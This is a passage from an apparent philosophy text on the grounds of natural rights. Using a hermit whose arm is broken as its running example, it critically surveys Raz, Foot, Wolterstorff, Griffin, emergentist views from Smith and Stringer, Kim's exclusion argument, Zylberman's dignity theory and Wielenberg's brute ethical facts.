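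Raz's account therefore presupposes that the hermit's well-being matters morally. On that assumption, the duty not to break his arm is owed to him because his well-being is the reason for it. Valentini would object that a reason for a duty does not by itself give the hermit standing to demand anything, but Raz never meant a right to require that standing. Raz does not explain why the hermit's well-being should give a duty to a visitor who is indifferent to it. If nothing further explains this, his theory ends in a basic moral principle, as Ross's did. The theory needs no lawgiver to get that far. It also avoids Bentham's charge of confusing hunger with bread, because it does not infer a right from a need alone. For example, a man with failing kidneys has a very strong interest in getting a stranger's healthy kidney, but the burden on the stranger normally means that he has no right to it.

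### The life form of a species

Anscombe had suggested that the virtues might be a norm for human beings in the way that a full set of teeth is. Her friend Philippa Foot (1920–2010) developed this idea in *Natural Goodness* (2001), drawing on the American philosopher Michael Thompson's account of living things. Thompson starts from sentences that naturalists write, such as "The cat has four legs." Together, many such sentences describe a species' life form, its characteristic way of growing, feeding and reproducing. They can be true even though some individuals are exceptions, such as cats that have lost a leg, and even when they don't describe most of the species. The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, even though most mayflies die too young to breed. If the cat has four legs, then a cat with three is missing something.

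Foot judges a living thing only by characteristics that play a part in the life of its species. A bird that lacks its kind's usual patch of colour may not be defective, but an owl that cannot see in the dark is. The same goes for behaviour, so there is something wrong with a wolf that eats its share but does not join the hunt, because wolves hunt together. Human beings cannot live well without cooperation, and they cannot cooperate unless they can rely on one another to keep promises and refrain from violence. Foot concludes that a human being with no concern for justice is defective, and that this is as much a fact about the natural world as the owl's bad eyesight.

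On this view, the visitor who breaks people's arms for fun is defective, but that does not yet show that the visitor wrongs the hermit. The owl that cannot see in the dark is also defective, yet it wrongs nobody, and we would not normally say that the wolf wrongs the pack.

Foot's discussion of promises is the best place to look for the missing step. She retells a story about the nineteenth-century Russian anthropologist Miklouho-Maclay, whose servant had taken the job on condition that Maclay never photograph him. Maclay was tempted to do it while the man was asleep. The man would never have known and would have suffered no harm, but Maclay kept his word. Foot thinks taking the picture would have been wrong, because so much human good depends on people's ability to bind one another by promises. This is a good explanation of why human beings need to treat promises as creating claims, but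 it less clearly explains why this man had a claim on this occasion, when ignoring it would have done no harm.

A follower of Foot could reply that giving and respecting claims is part of how human beings live, so a full description of the species already includes it. But this assumes the right in the description instead of deriving it, and anyone who doubts that human beings have natural rights will say the description shows only that people *believe* they owe one another things. In "What Is It to Wrong Someone?" (2004), Thompson distinguishes wronging somebody from merely doing wrong and discusses a related difficulty. If the visitor can wrong the hermit only because they share the human life form, it is unclear how an intelligent visitor of another species could wrong the hermit by breaking his arm.

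It is also unclear which human habits count, since human beings cooperate but have also raided and enslaved strangers for thousands of years. In *Rights and Virtues*, Gewirth argued that MacIntyre's account of the virtues suffers from "moral indeterminacy" because it allows morally opposed outcomes, and he concluded that virtues must be based on rights. Many raiders have lived long and raised large families, so Foot can exclude raiding from a good human life only if her conception of a good life already rules out prospering through injustice. People can also ask, as Moore would, whether a trait that serves human life is really good, but this shows only that "good" and "serves human life" differ in meaning.

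### Whether natural purposes need a god

The American philosopher William Lane Craig argues that objective moral values and duties could not exist without God, and that since they do exist, so does God. In *Objectively Wrong!*, Fernández Gel (2026) replies on behalf of the Aristotelians that a concession in Craig's work, combined with their understanding of morality, implies that values and duties are in principle independent of God's existence. If what is good for human beings depends on what they are, then it is good for them whether or not somebody made them. Grotius had made much the same point about sociable creatures. Fernández Gel thinks Craig's most promising answer is to argue that evolution casts doubt on our moral beliefs, and considers how a naturalist could respond.

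Joseph Huffling, who follows Aquinas, agrees that morality depends on human nature. In his 2025 contribution to Sterba's collection, he argues that this doesn't help atheists, because they cannot explain how human nature could have a purpose. But atheists do seem able to explain some purposes. Hearts exist because hearts that pumped blood kept their owners alive long enough to have offspring, so biologists can say, without mentioning a designer, that hearts are for pumping blood. Huffling would have a stronger argument if he said that evolution supplies the wrong purposes. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and violence against strangers may sometimes have done so. Foot therefore kept her notion of a function separate from the evolutionary one.

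A designer would not necessarily supply the right purposes. A couple might have a child to run their farm. If she becomes a dentist, she has failed to do what they made her for, but that alone does not make her a defective person or mean that she has wronged them. A god's purposes would likewise need some further authority to bind human beings, which is the problem Pufendorf had with his right of creation. If the god intended people not to beat each other, the visitor who beat the hermit would go against that intention, but this does not explain why he would also wrong the hermit.

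### Unequal capacities

The hermit is an adult who can reason, make plans and object to the visitor's behaviour. A newborn can do none of these things, and some adults with severe dementia or brain damage no longer can. People who have these abilities have them to different degrees. Yet believers in human rights, meaning the moral rights that people have simply as human beings, usually say that everyone has these rights equally. If a capacity grounds a right, it seems that people without the capacity should not have the right, and people with more of the capacity should perhaps have a stronger right.

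Gewirth accepted part of this. In *Reason and Morality* he held that beings who fall short of full agency have the rights to freedom and well-being in proportion to how closely they approach it. Beyleveld thinks this is a mistake, because on his account having one of these rights includes being able to release others from their duties, and a being either can do that or cannot. This would leave partial agents without these rights, so he adds a rule of caution. Since nobody can observe another's agency directly, people must treat whoever behaves like an agent as one, and take some care with other beings in case they are agents too. This gives a baby some protection. But breaking a baby's arm seems to wrong the baby because it hurts, not because there is a small chance that the baby is an agent.

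Hart's theory faced a similar difficulty. He described a right-holder as a "small-scale sovereign" over another person's duty, able to enforce it or waive it. Van Duffel notes that babies cannot exercise this control and so would have no rights, which many critics think is enough to refute the theory.

Raz's theory accounts better for babies' rights, since babies have interests. A broken arm harms a baby or a philosopher seriously enough to put others under a duty, regardless of how well the person can reason. The theory still depends on the assumption that the well-being of each has ultimate value. For their rights to be equal, their well-being presumably has to matter equally too.

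### Worth that God bestows

The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff believes that no secular theory can justify that assumption. In *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008) he examines proposals from Kant, Dworkin and Gewirth. According to Wright's *The Disintegration of the Idea of Human Rights* (2010), Wolterstorff's general objection is that the characteristics secular writers point to are too trivial to support human rights, are missing in some human beings, or come in degrees and so undermine equality.

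Wolterstorff's own answer is that God loves every human being equally and permanently, and that this love gives each of them worth. He compares it to a child's love for a teddy bear, which does not depend on the bear's qualities and continues when the bear is worn and dirty. Someone who throws the bear away may wrong the child, although it is no better than thousands of others. God's love is likewise not a response to anything people can do, so the baby and the philosopher have the same worth. On this view, rights exist because God loves people, which distinguishes it from a theory of divine commands.

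The argument is conditional, because Wolterstorff does not try to prove that such a God exists. Wright observes that someone who finds this the only convincing account of human rights could treat that as some evidence that God exists. Someone more confident in Wolterstorff's objections to secular theories than in God's existence might instead conclude that there are no equal human rights.

Wright's main criticism compares the hermit to the teddy bear. Someone who throws the bear away wrongs the child who loves it, but not the bear. Likewise, someone who beats the hermit wrongs God, who loves him, but it is unclear why this also wrongs the hermit. Locke's argument from God's ownership had the same gap. Wolterstorff replied to another critic, Paul Weithman, that an honour bestowed on a person is a form of worth. This is true of a knighthood, which does belong to the knight. A further reply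 is that human beings, unlike bears, can be wronged. But the child loves the bear too, so the difference must be a fact about the hermit of the sort the secular theories began with, such as that he can suffer or has a life of his own to lead.

The theory has other problems. God's love does not depend on any quality in the people he loves, so if he had loved everyone except the hermit, the visitor could have beaten the hermit without violating a right. Wright also asks how anyone could establish from history that God loves all people equally. And God's love creates duties for other people only if they ought to respect what God loves. His love does not seem to make that principle true, so Wolterstorff, like Raz, relies on a moral principle that he has not grounded in the source he gives for rights.

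### Secular answers to the problem

In *On Human Rights* (2008), the philosopher James Griffin holds that human rights protect personhood, the ability to form and pursue a conception of a worthwhile life. This requires autonomy in choosing, a minimum of education and resources, and liberty from others who would block the way. Anyone above the threshold of personhood has human rights, and being further above it does not bring more of them. Babies and people with the most severe mental disabilities are below it, so they have no human rights. Griffin accepts this result, which Wolterstorff wanted to avoid, but insists that others have weighty obligations towards them.

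This keeps the idea of human rights fairly definite, which was one of Griffin's aims. But it gives an odd explanation of the hermit's right. A broken arm interferes with his plans for a few weeks, and he can go on forming a conception of a worthwhile life throughout. He would complain mostly of the pain. If the visitor broke a baby's arm, the baby would suffer much the same pain, but on Griffin's account only the hermit's injury could violate a human right.

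John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) had already used such a threshold. Rawls noted that all points inside a circle are equally inside it, although some are nearer the centre. Similarly, people might have equal claims because they all have the minimum capacity for a sense of justice, although some have much more of that capacity than others. Equal rights can therefore rest on unequal abilities without contradiction. A defender of the threshold must still explain why reaching it matters so much if differences above it do not matter at all.

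Flew proposes to ascribe rights only to those who can claim them and can accept the duty to respect the rights of others, or who are "capable of becoming capable" of this. He adds the last alternative to include babies. Animals do not qualify, though he thinks people should treat them kindly. The proposal leaves out adults who permanently lack these abilities. It is also unclear why a future ability should give someone a right now, since a medical student is capable of becoming a doctor but may not yet prescribe drugs. The Aristotelians can include the adults whom Flew leaves out. They can argue that a human being who will never reason still belongs to a species whose life form includes reasoning, just as a cat with three legs is still a cat. But they have to explain why the species' characteristic abilities should determine how others may treat an individual who lacks them.

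In a 1962 essay that Düwell and his co-editors discuss, Gregory Vlastos denied that the basis of rights lies in people's abilities. People grade one another as violinists or as students, but he thought that these practices presuppose an equal worth that people have as human beings and that nobody grades. This describes how many people think, but it gives a sceptic no reason to believe they are right.

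Perhaps no single capacity has to ground every right. A person can consent to a boxing match only if he understands what he is agreeing to, so the hermit can consent and the baby cannot. But a person may have a right not to have his arm broken simply because a broken arm would be bad for him. If so, the variety of human abilities is no objection to the hermit and the baby both having that right, though dogs would seem to have a similar right, which Flew and Griffin would deny.

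## Rights as emergent properties or dispositions of persons (from 2010)

Every theory that starts from human agency, interests or nature has to derive rights from facts that are not about rights. Another proposal is that this derivation is unnecessary because rights are emergent properties of persons. None of the hermit's cells has a right to anything, but together they form a person, and on this view his rights are a new property of the whole.

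### Weak and strong emergence

A property is weakly emergent if it belongs to a whole and not to its parts, but follows in principle from facts about the parts and their arrangement. The backward motion of a traffic jam is an example. The cars only move forwards, but the jam often moves backwards because cars join it at the rear while others leave at the front. A mathematician who knew how each driver reacts to the car ahead could predict this.

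A strongly emergent property would not follow, even in principle, from facts about the parts of the thing that has it, and it would have causal powers of its own. There is no uncontroversial example. The American philosopher Ryan Stringer (2017), in *Realist Ethical Naturalism for Ethical Non-Naturalists*, thinks consciousness is the most promising candidate outside ethics. A brain is conscious although no single brain cell is, and someone who knew everything about the cells might still be unable to deduce that the brain feels pain.

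Supervenience is a weaker idea than either kind of emergence, because it is only a pattern, and emergence is one possible explanation of that pattern. Consciousness would supervene on the brain if feelings emerged from brains, but also if feelings were brain activity, or if a god necessarily gave the same feelings to every pair of matching brains.

Weak emergence fits easily with grounding. The movements of the cars ground the movement of the jam, which is nothing more than cars moving in a certain way. A strongly emergent property is supposed to be "something over and above" its base (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Emergence in Mind*). The base still determines the property, so some philosophers might call this grounding too. But on the strong view, understanding brain cells would not show anyone why they give rise to pain, whereas understanding the bonds in a bowl shows why it is brittle.

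People who say that rights emerge claim both that persons emerge from biological matter and that rights emerge from persons or belong to them because of what persons are. One can accept the first claim and reject the second. Bentham, for instance, could have agreed that consciousness strongly emerges from the brain and still insisted that only law gives a conscious being any rights.

### Smith's emergent persons

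In *What Is a Person?* (2010), according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the American sociologist Christian Smith defines a normally developed human person as an embodied centre of conscious experience that lasts through time, causes its own responsible actions, makes moral commitments and seeks loving relationships with others. This centre emerges from a person's capacities and then directs them. Smith also holds that persons have dignity whatever their capacities, even when comatose.

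The reviewer complains that Smith's test for emergence is too easy to pass. Smith says that an emergent whole is more than the sum of its parts and has new causal capacities. But the arrangement of the stars in the Big Dipper causes people on Earth to see a dipper shape, which no star could do alone. Smith counts Monet's *Water Lilies* as emergent, though its dabs of paint seem to interact no more than the stars do. He says mixed chicken feed is not emergent because nothing important happens in the mixing, but farmers evidently think the mixing is worth paying for.

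A human being is far more organised than chicken feed, so Smith could keep the first claim by making his test stricter. The examples are a bigger problem for the second claim, because Smith thinks hurricanes are also emergent, and hurricanes have no rights. Being emergent therefore does not give something rights, and Smith needs to explain what about persons does.

The reviewer says that Smith asserts his view of dignity without arguing for it. The view is also hard to reconcile with emergence. An emergent property depends on its base, as a traffic jam depends on the drivers and disappears when they go home. If dignity emerged from the capacities that make someone a centre of experience, we would expect a person who permanently lost those capacities to lose their dignity too. Smith denies that they would, which suggests that on his view dignity has some other source.

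In Christian Scholar's Review, he quotes a passage from his book in which he calls his own reasons for believing in dignity "at rock bottom theistic". He adds that he would like an account that people without religious beliefs could share, and he expects dignity to be apparent in ordinary experience even if it ultimately comes from God.

Smith also doubts that people who believe in nothing beyond nature are entitled to believe in universal human rights. In a passage from his 2019 book *Atheist Overreach*, collected in *Brilliant Reflection from Christian Smith* (gcarkner, 2023), he says that such people may promote human rights, but "only as an arbitrary, subjective, personal preference". He already had this doubt a year before the book on persons, when his essay *Does naturalism warrant a moral belief in universal benevolence and human rights?* (2009) appeared.

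He argues that secular theories of rights either fail on their own terms or borrow assumptions from Judaism, Christianity or some other moral tradition. Such borrowing would not show that the assumptions are false or that they depend on God. Astronomers inherited many of their observations from astrologers, and this did not make the observations less accurate.

Smith's two positions are also hard to combine. If persons and their dignity both emerge from matter, an atheist can believe in both and appeal to more than personal preference. But if Smith is right about atheists, emergence can at most explain how persons come to exist, and God has to supply their dignity. His work therefore offers some support for the first claim but very little for the second.

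### Stringer's emergent moral properties

Stringer makes the second claim directly, about moral properties in general. He wants to combine moral naturalism with Moore's conviction that moral properties are different in kind from everything science describes. Other naturalists say that wrongness is identical to some natural property, as water is identical to H2O, or that natural properties constitute it, as bronze constitutes a statue. Stringer says that it emerges from them. His definition of an emergent property is, in substance:

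A property P of a thing emerges from the thing's more basic properties B if and only if

1. P is real and objective;
2. P depends on B and B determines P, but not the other way round;
3. P is different in kind from B;
4. P is not reducible to B;
5. P has causal effects;
6. nobody could predict P from knowledge of B alone;
7. nothing explains why P arises from B; and
8. nobody could deduce P from B alone.

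He counts such properties as natural because they arise from natural properties without help from a god or spirit. If the hermit's right were such a property, no authority would have to confer it.

Stringer defends the theory on the ground that it accounts for several things moral realists already want to say. Condition 8, for example, explains why no description of a beating in purely non-moral terms logically entails that the beating is wrong. Simon Blackburn asked in 1971 how realists can accept this lack of entailment and also hold that two acts alike in every natural respect must be alike morally. Stringer answers that wrongness emerges from an act's natural properties necessarily and at the same moment, so an act cannot have those properties without being wrong.

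The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as an open question whether moral supervenience holds only in worlds with our laws of nature or in every possible world. Philosophers of mind usually take emergence to hold only in worlds with our laws, so that a brain exactly like the hermit's might feel nothing in a universe with different ones. If rights emerged in the same way, then in some universe with different laws, a hermit who suffered exactly as ours does would have no claim against his attacker. Few believers in natural rights would accept this. Stringer therefore holds that moral emergence is necessary in every possible world, and asks why emergence could not be. He may be right that it could, but he has built this necessity into the theory to answer Blackburn and has not explained it.

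Stringer is more worried by another difficulty. A thing normally has emergent properties because its parts are arranged in a complicated way, but pain seems to be bad just because of how it feels. He replies that the bad thing is a sentient being's being in pain, which is complicated enough. He adds that even if moral properties sometimes had a simple base, they could still satisfy his eight conditions. But this second reply gives up much of the idea's original appeal, which was that organisation can produce something new. The organisation of the hermit's body explains how he can feel pain and make plans. It is less clear that organisation has anything further to do with his having a right once he can do those things.

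The theory also leaves open which moral properties there are. Stringer says ordinary moral theory has to settle which natural properties make acts right or wrong. If utilitarianism is correct, wrongness might emerge from an act's failure to produce the most pleasure, and the visitor would owe nothing to the hermit in particular. A believer in natural rights would have to add that being owed something is one of the emergent properties.

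### Whether "emergent" explains anything

"Emergence and Formation", a column in *First Things*, disputes Smith's claim that emergent properties are irreducible. Smith had pointed out that hydrogen and oxygen both encourage fires, but water puts them out. The columnist replies that this property of water differs from any property of hydrogen or oxygen but still reduces to the way the two combine. Smith's other example was a computer, which has functions that none of its parts has. The columnist answers that anything a computer does beyond what its physical parts jointly determine comes from the mind of its designer or user. The columnist argues that if a property were irreducible to the matter it emerged from, "emergence" would name "some kind of magical transition".

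The columnist is right about water, which is a case of weak emergence. The accusation of magic is less persuasive. Nineteenth-century physicists could not derive electrical forces from the mechanics they had, so they came to accept electric charge as a basic feature of the world, and nobody now thinks that was magical. Electric charge did, however, explain many measurements, while emergent rights explain none. The columnist is also not a materialist. He thinks consciousness is irreducible and concludes that matter needs a soul to give it form. Readers who find it mysterious that a brain produces a mind may find it equally mysterious that a soul joins a brain.

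Even if strong emergence is possible, it may not explain why the hermit has a right. A follower of Stringer could say that the hermit is a conscious being with plans of his own, and that rights emerge from this. Stringer's own answer to why rights should emerge from this is "It just does." He regards that as a strength, because all explanations end somewhere and emergence, being inexplicable by definition, is an ideal place to end. He compares it to identity. Once we know that water is H2O, there is no point in asking why the two always go together.

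There is no point in asking why water comes with H2O, because they are one thing. According to Stringer, however, a right and its base are two things, so it makes sense to ask why one comes with the other, even if there is no answer. Calling the right emergent doesn't explain this, and it rules out ever finding an explanation. Like Ross's theory, this one therefore seems to end with a link between natural and moral facts that nothing further explains.

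Stringer would say that defenders of basic principles have the order of explanation backwards. The philosopher David Enoch compares moral principles to a law on drinking. Whether a person may legally drink depends on her age because the law sets a minimum age. Enoch thinks the content of moral principles likewise explains why certain natural facts matter morally. Stringer objects that a principle such as "an act is right just in case it has the best consequences" states only that two properties always occur together, not which determines the other. But a principle can specify which property determines the other, as the revised version of Ross's principle about injury does with the word "thereby", so Stringer's objection does not apply to such principles.

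### Kim's exclusion argument

Condition 5 requires emergent properties to have effects. The Korean-American philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1934–2019) argued that strongly emergent properties cannot have any, at least if physics is complete. Suppose the hermit cries out in pain when the visitor hits him. The argument runs:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The cry is a physical event, so events in the hermit's nerves and brain were sufficient to cause it.
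3. If the pain is distinct from those events, it was either a second sufficient cause or not a cause at all.
4. It is not credible that every cry of pain has two sufficient causes, like the death of a man whom two marksmen happen to shoot at the same instant.
5. So if the pain is distinct from the physical events, it did not cause the cry.

Jessica Wilson, whose *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021) is a leading book on the subject, calls this kind of problem "the most pressing challenge" to emergence. Onnis reports in *Questioning, Rather Than Solving, the Problem of Higher-Level Causation* that Wilson sees only two ways to answer it, one for each kind of emergence. A believer in strong emergence can reject step 1 and say that some bodily movements have no sufficient physical cause. A believer in weak emergence can say that the emergent property shares its causal powers with its base. A traffic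 jam and the cars in it can both make someone late without being rival causes, because the jam has no powers that the cars lack. Bennett (2024) argues in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy* that gaining the advantages of this second answer requires accepting more than it seems to.

Other philosophers dispute how general the argument is. In a dissertation at Arizona State University, Watson argues that Kim uses "sufficient" in more than one sense, and that emergent causes would not commit anyone to widespread double causation. In *Supervenient emergentism and mereological emergentism*, Dwayne Moore (2015) allows that the argument may work against views on which mental properties supervene on physical ones, but he thinks nobody has shown that it works against the older view of Samuel Alexander and C. Lloyd Morgan, which is about wholes and their parts.

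The case is harder to make for rights than for pain, because it is difficult to find anything that a right seems to cause. If the visitor lowers his fist because he realises that the hermit has a right not to be hit, his *belief* makes him lower it, and he would have lowered it even if the belief had been false. Ryan Stringer has tried to find better cases, and his PhilPeople page lists a 2021 article in which he presents examples of moral causation. Moral realists often argue that the injustice of slavery helped to cause revolts against it. Critics answer that the whippings, the forced separation of families and the anger they produced were enough to cause the revolts.

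Stringer could adopt the weak emergentist answer that the injustice shares its causal powers with the whippings and separations, but then it is unclear in what sense moral properties are additions to the world. He wants them to bring new powers into the world, which would expose them to Kim's argument. A thesis from Utrecht, *A critical examination of a non-naturalist’s explanation of moral supervenience*, applies that argument even to Russ Shafer-Landau's theory that natural properties wholly constitute moral ones, so claiming only constitution may not remove the problem.

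A believer in natural rights can answer Kim's argument more easily by denying that rights need effects. A debt that both parties have forgotten influences nobody, but it is still a debt. By Stringer's definition, a right without effects would not be emergent, so anyone who gives this answer has to reject his theory. Kim's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to emergentism about rights than to the belief that people have them.

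### A claim between two people

The hermit's right is a claim against the visitor, but an emergent property is supposed to arise from the parts of the thing that has it. Even if a new property arises from the hermit's cells, it is unclear how that property could impose a duty on a man who has just walked into the valley.

The right might emerge from the two men together, but emergence normally requires parts that form an organised whole, like the cars in a jam or the cells in a brain, which affect one another. The hermit presumably also has a claim against a stranger on another continent that she not post him a bomb, although the two have never affected each other in any way that matters. They don't seem to form an organised whole unless any two people do, and on that standard the stars of the Big Dipper would form one too.

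Smith emphasises relationships, and Christianity Today's *An Ambitious Sociology* quotes his remark that people's capacities would not develop normally without "regular and intense social interaction with other humans". This may well be true, but it concerns how the hermit became the person he is. His right holds as much against the visitor, who did not talk to him as he developed, as against his parents, who did.

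A property can belong to one thing and still concern others. For example, a mushroom can be poisonous to humans even if it grows in a forest no one has ever entered. Its poisonousness depends on its own chemistry, but we cannot define the property without mentioning people who might eat it. Philosophers call such properties dispositions, and perhaps a right is something similar.

### Zylberman's alternative

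Ariel Zylberman (2025) develops this idea in *Dignity and Rights*, beginning with a dilemma for theories that try to explain rights entirely in other terms. Either the explanation avoids mentioning rights and is probably not sufficient for a right, or it is sufficient only because it assumes rights somewhere.

In one of his examples, a man decides that Michelangelo's *David* is pornographic and smashes it. The man has destroyed something of great value for its own sake, but he has not wronged the statue. So something can have such value without anybody owing it anything, and those who base the hermit's rights on his value need a further premise. If they add that his value is the sort that others owe it to him to respect, they have assumed what they wanted to explain.

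Zylberman makes the same objection to Darby's view. He takes Darby to hold that a moral right exists where a society has an established and morally justified way of treating people. But a society could have an established and justified practice in which the rich pay for every child's schooling out of Christian charity, and the children may still have no right to the money. Darby could require the society to regard the schooling as something it *owes* to the children, but then he would be using the idea of a right to explain rights.

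Zylberman finds this dilemma in existing theories but does not prove that every such theory must fail. The dilemma also does more damage to definitions of rights than to claims about what grounds them. Atomic bonds make the bowl brittle, even though the idea of a bond between atoms does not contain the idea of brittleness. Likewise, someone who thinks the hermit's capacity to suffer grounds his right can admit that the meaning of "can suffer" does not entail "has a right". She still has to explain why the capacity would ground the right, but Zylberman has not shown that it doesn't.

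His own theory uses the idea of a kind. What a toaster is settles what makes a toaster good, and some toasters are better than others. Following Vlastos, Zylberman calls this sort of goodness merit and distinguishes it from worth, which does not come in degrees. He then suggests that some kinds are "worth-fixing":

A has dignity if and only if A belongs to a kind K, and K is a worth-fixing kind.

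Rights specify what this worth requires of other people. In his scheme, a right is natural if members of a worth-fixing kind need it to act or live as their dignity requires, and it calls for recognition by others. His examples include rights not to be tortured, enslaved or deceived. Since membership in the kind is enough, a neglected two-year-old has rights even though she cannot yet demand or waive anything.

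The comparison with solubility explains how such a right could exist before anyone recognises it. Water can dissolve salt even if nobody ever adds any, but this ability becomes fully actual only when the water meets salt, which Zylberman, borrowing a term from the philosopher C. B. Martin, calls its reciprocal partner. Similarly, the hermit has his right before the visitor arrives, and it becomes fully actual when the visitor recognises it by keeping his hands to himself. No custom or government has to create the right. It belongs to the hermit but is directed at others, which the emergence theory could not easily explain.

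Zylberman thinks this also shows why it matters so much whether people recognise one another's rights. If no mistreatment could affect dignity, he argues, protecting it would be like paying guards to watch a diamond that nobody could steal. On his theory, the visitor who ignores the hermit's right prevents it from being fully realised. But there is a simpler reason to protect people even if their dignity cannot be damaged, because mistreatment can still harm them, as it could harm the hermit's arm and his peace of mind.

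The comparison also cannot explain why anybody should recognise a right, only how a right might exist unrecognised. Dispositions concern what *would* happen in certain conditions, while rights concern what *ought* to happen. Oil does nothing wrong when it fails to dissolve salt, but the visitor wrongs the hermit if he fails to respond to the hermit's right. To explain why anybody should recognise rights, Zylberman relies on the claim that human beings are a worth-fixing kind.

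### Whether the circle is harmless

Zylberman explains dignity as a form of worth that entails rights, and natural rights as what dignity requires. He admits that this is circular and tells readers to "stop worrying about circularity". Following the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, he argues that circularity is a fault only in an explanation that tries to break an idea down into simpler ones. He instead tries to show how several basic ideas depend on one another.

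The circle does seem harmless for that purpose. No one can explain what a buyer is without mentioning sellers, or the reverse, but children learn both ideas easily by watching people shop. Dignity and rights may be connected in the same way. But ideas can fit together and still apply to nothing. There are no witches, even though we can define a witch as someone who casts spells and a spell as what a witch casts.

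The circularity is a bigger problem if the question is what makes it true that the hermit has a right. If he has the right because he has dignity, and has dignity because he has such rights, then each fact is supposed to ground the other, which most philosophers think is impossible. Zylberman can avoid this by saying that the hermit has both because he is human and human beings are a worth-fixing kind. But if "worth-fixing" only means that members of the kind have dignity and rights, the explanation is only that the hermit has rights because he belongs to a kind whose members have them. If it means something more, Zylberman has to say what, and he then faces his own dilemma.

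He deliberately leaves open which kinds are worth-fixing and what makes them so. He allows that they might include only rational beings, all sentient beings, or all living things, including the hermit's cabbages. The theory therefore describes what a right would be like if someone had one, but does not yet establish whether the hermit has one.

Zylberman gives a reason to believe that people have natural rights. He argues that nobody can wrong a person who has no claim. Without natural rights, then, the visitor could act wrongly where no law or custom held, but he could not wrong the hermit, and nobody could have wronged a slave whose society recognised no rights in him. Valentini can avoid this conclusion because her weaker sense of "wronging" requires no claim. A reader who thinks that the visitor wrongs the hermit in the stronger sense should accept Zylberman's conclusion. She would then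 have good reason to believe that the hermit has a right, but would still not know what, if anything, about human beings gives them such rights.

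## Rights resting on brute moral facts (from 2009)

Ryan Stringer asked why rights should emerge from conscious beings and answered that they just do. Erik Wielenberg, an American philosopher, agrees that the explanation of rights stops somewhere, but one step later. He thinks that facts about the hermit explain why the hermit has a right not to be beaten, but that nothing explains the general principle connecting such facts with rights. In his view, this principle would be true in any possible universe, with or without a god.

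### Basic ethical facts

Wielenberg begins with states of affairs, which are ways that things are or could have been. One example is the hermit's being bald. This state of affairs exists as an abstract object even if the hermit has a full head of hair, but in that case it does not obtain. Facts are the states of affairs that obtain.

Wielenberg calls a moral fact a basic ethical fact if it is necessary, brute and substantive. "Substantive" excludes empty truths, such as that all bachelors are unmarried. His examples are that pain is bad in itself, that inflicting it just for fun is wrong, and that it is just to give people what they deserve. Most moral facts are not basic. For example, it is wrong to press a button for fun if pressing it would torture an innocent person, but pressing the same button would have been harmless if it had been wired differently.

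His principle about rights is, in substance:

Necessarily, a being has certain rights, including rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, if it can reason, suffer and be happy, tell right from wrong and choose between them, and set goals for itself.

Thomas Jefferson wrote in the American Declaration of Independence that the Creator endowed people with these rights. Wielenberg says evolution endowed people with them, by producing creatures with the capacities on the list. Nobody intended this, so it is in a sense an accident that people have rights. He thinks the rights are no less real for that, and this seems correct, since someone who gets rich by winning a lottery can still pay their bills.

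Wielenberg's principle is explicitly about rights, so he does not have to derive them from needs or purposes, as Gewirth and Foot tried to do. But other people can posit principles in the same way. A medieval lord might have proposed, as a basic ethical fact, that anyone of noble birth has a right to the labour of peasants. The lord would also say that his principle is brute, so if Wielenberg's is true and the lord's is false, bruteness is not the reason. People need some other reason to believe one principle and reject the other, and whether they could have such a reason is a question about moral knowledge.

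Moral Apologetics' *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 2)* objects that infants and people with dementia lack the capacities on the list, so they would seem to have no rights. But Wielenberg says in a footnote that the capacities are sufficient for having these rights, not that they are necessary. He could therefore cover infants by adding a principle that any being that can suffer has a right not to be hurt for fun, but this would be another principle that nothing explains.

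### The brute principle and the explained right

It is easy to assume that if rights rest on brute facts, then nothing about the hermit explains why he has one. On Wielenberg's view the explanation, applied to the beating, goes like this:

1. The hermit can reason, suffer, set himself goals, and so on.
2. Any being that can do these things has, in virtue of that, a right not to be beaten for fun.
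3. So the hermit has a right not to be beaten for fun.

Biology and psychology can explain the first step, and the first two steps together explain the third. Only the second step is brute. The philosopher Gideon Rosen calls views of this type bridge-law non-naturalism. *A Tension in Some Non-Naturalistic Explanations of Moral Truths* (Van Doorn 2023) compares their explanations to those in physics. Two boulders attract each other with a certain force because of their masses, the distance between them and the law of gravitation. Together these explain the attraction, even if nobody can explain the law.

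This distinction answers one of the objections in Copan (2013), in *Grounding Human Rights*. Copan, a Christian philosopher, argues that a right, like a title, has to come from something. Wielenberg can agree, because on his view the hermit's right comes from the hermit's capacities. Copan's main objection is to the principle. He doubts that unguided processes acting on worthless atoms could produce anything of worth, and sums this up in the slogan "From valuelessness valuelessness comes." This is doubtful as a general rule about wholes and parts, since written jokes can be funny even though no letter of the alphabet is. Copan needs a reason beyond the slogan to think that value in particular cannot arise this way.

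He also thinks it would be an astonishing coincidence if moral principles existed first and evolution then happened to produce creatures whom they bind. But the principles are conditional. A principle about beings who can reason and suffer would have been true even if no such beings had ever lived, just as there are truths about million-sided polygons that nobody will ever draw. If there is a coincidence, it is that the creatures bound by the principles also came to believe them, which is again a question about moral knowledge.

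Emergence may explain how an animal made of cells came to be able to suffer and plan, which is part of the first step. Calling the second step brute means that nothing explains why beings with those capacities have rights. Someone could accept both claims, or could believe that God made the hermit's mind and still consider the second step brute. Wielenberg is an atheist, but he points out that his view of morality is compatible with theism.

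### What "makes" an act wrong

J. L. Mackie asked what "because" means when we say that an act is wrong because it is cruel. In 2009 Wielenberg answered that cruelty for fun is wrong in every possible circumstance, and that Mackie assumes without argument that there is no such necessity. That may be so, but the answer is incomplete, since a necessary connection may not be an explanation. It is also true in every possible circumstance that if someone is cruel, two and two make four, but the cruelty does not explain the arithmetic.

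In *Robust Ethics* (2014), Wielenberg replaces this answer with a relation he calls "making". Non-moral properties make moral properties present, which is why two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Pölzler (2015), in *Review of Erik J. Wielenberg*, explains that Wielenberg thinks of making as an especially robust kind of causation. When a match lights a fire, the fire comes slightly later and depends on laws of chemistry, but if the hermit's capacities give him rights, they do so at once and necessarily, without relying on any law of nature. Wielenberg models this on the way many theists believe God keeps the world in existence by willing it.

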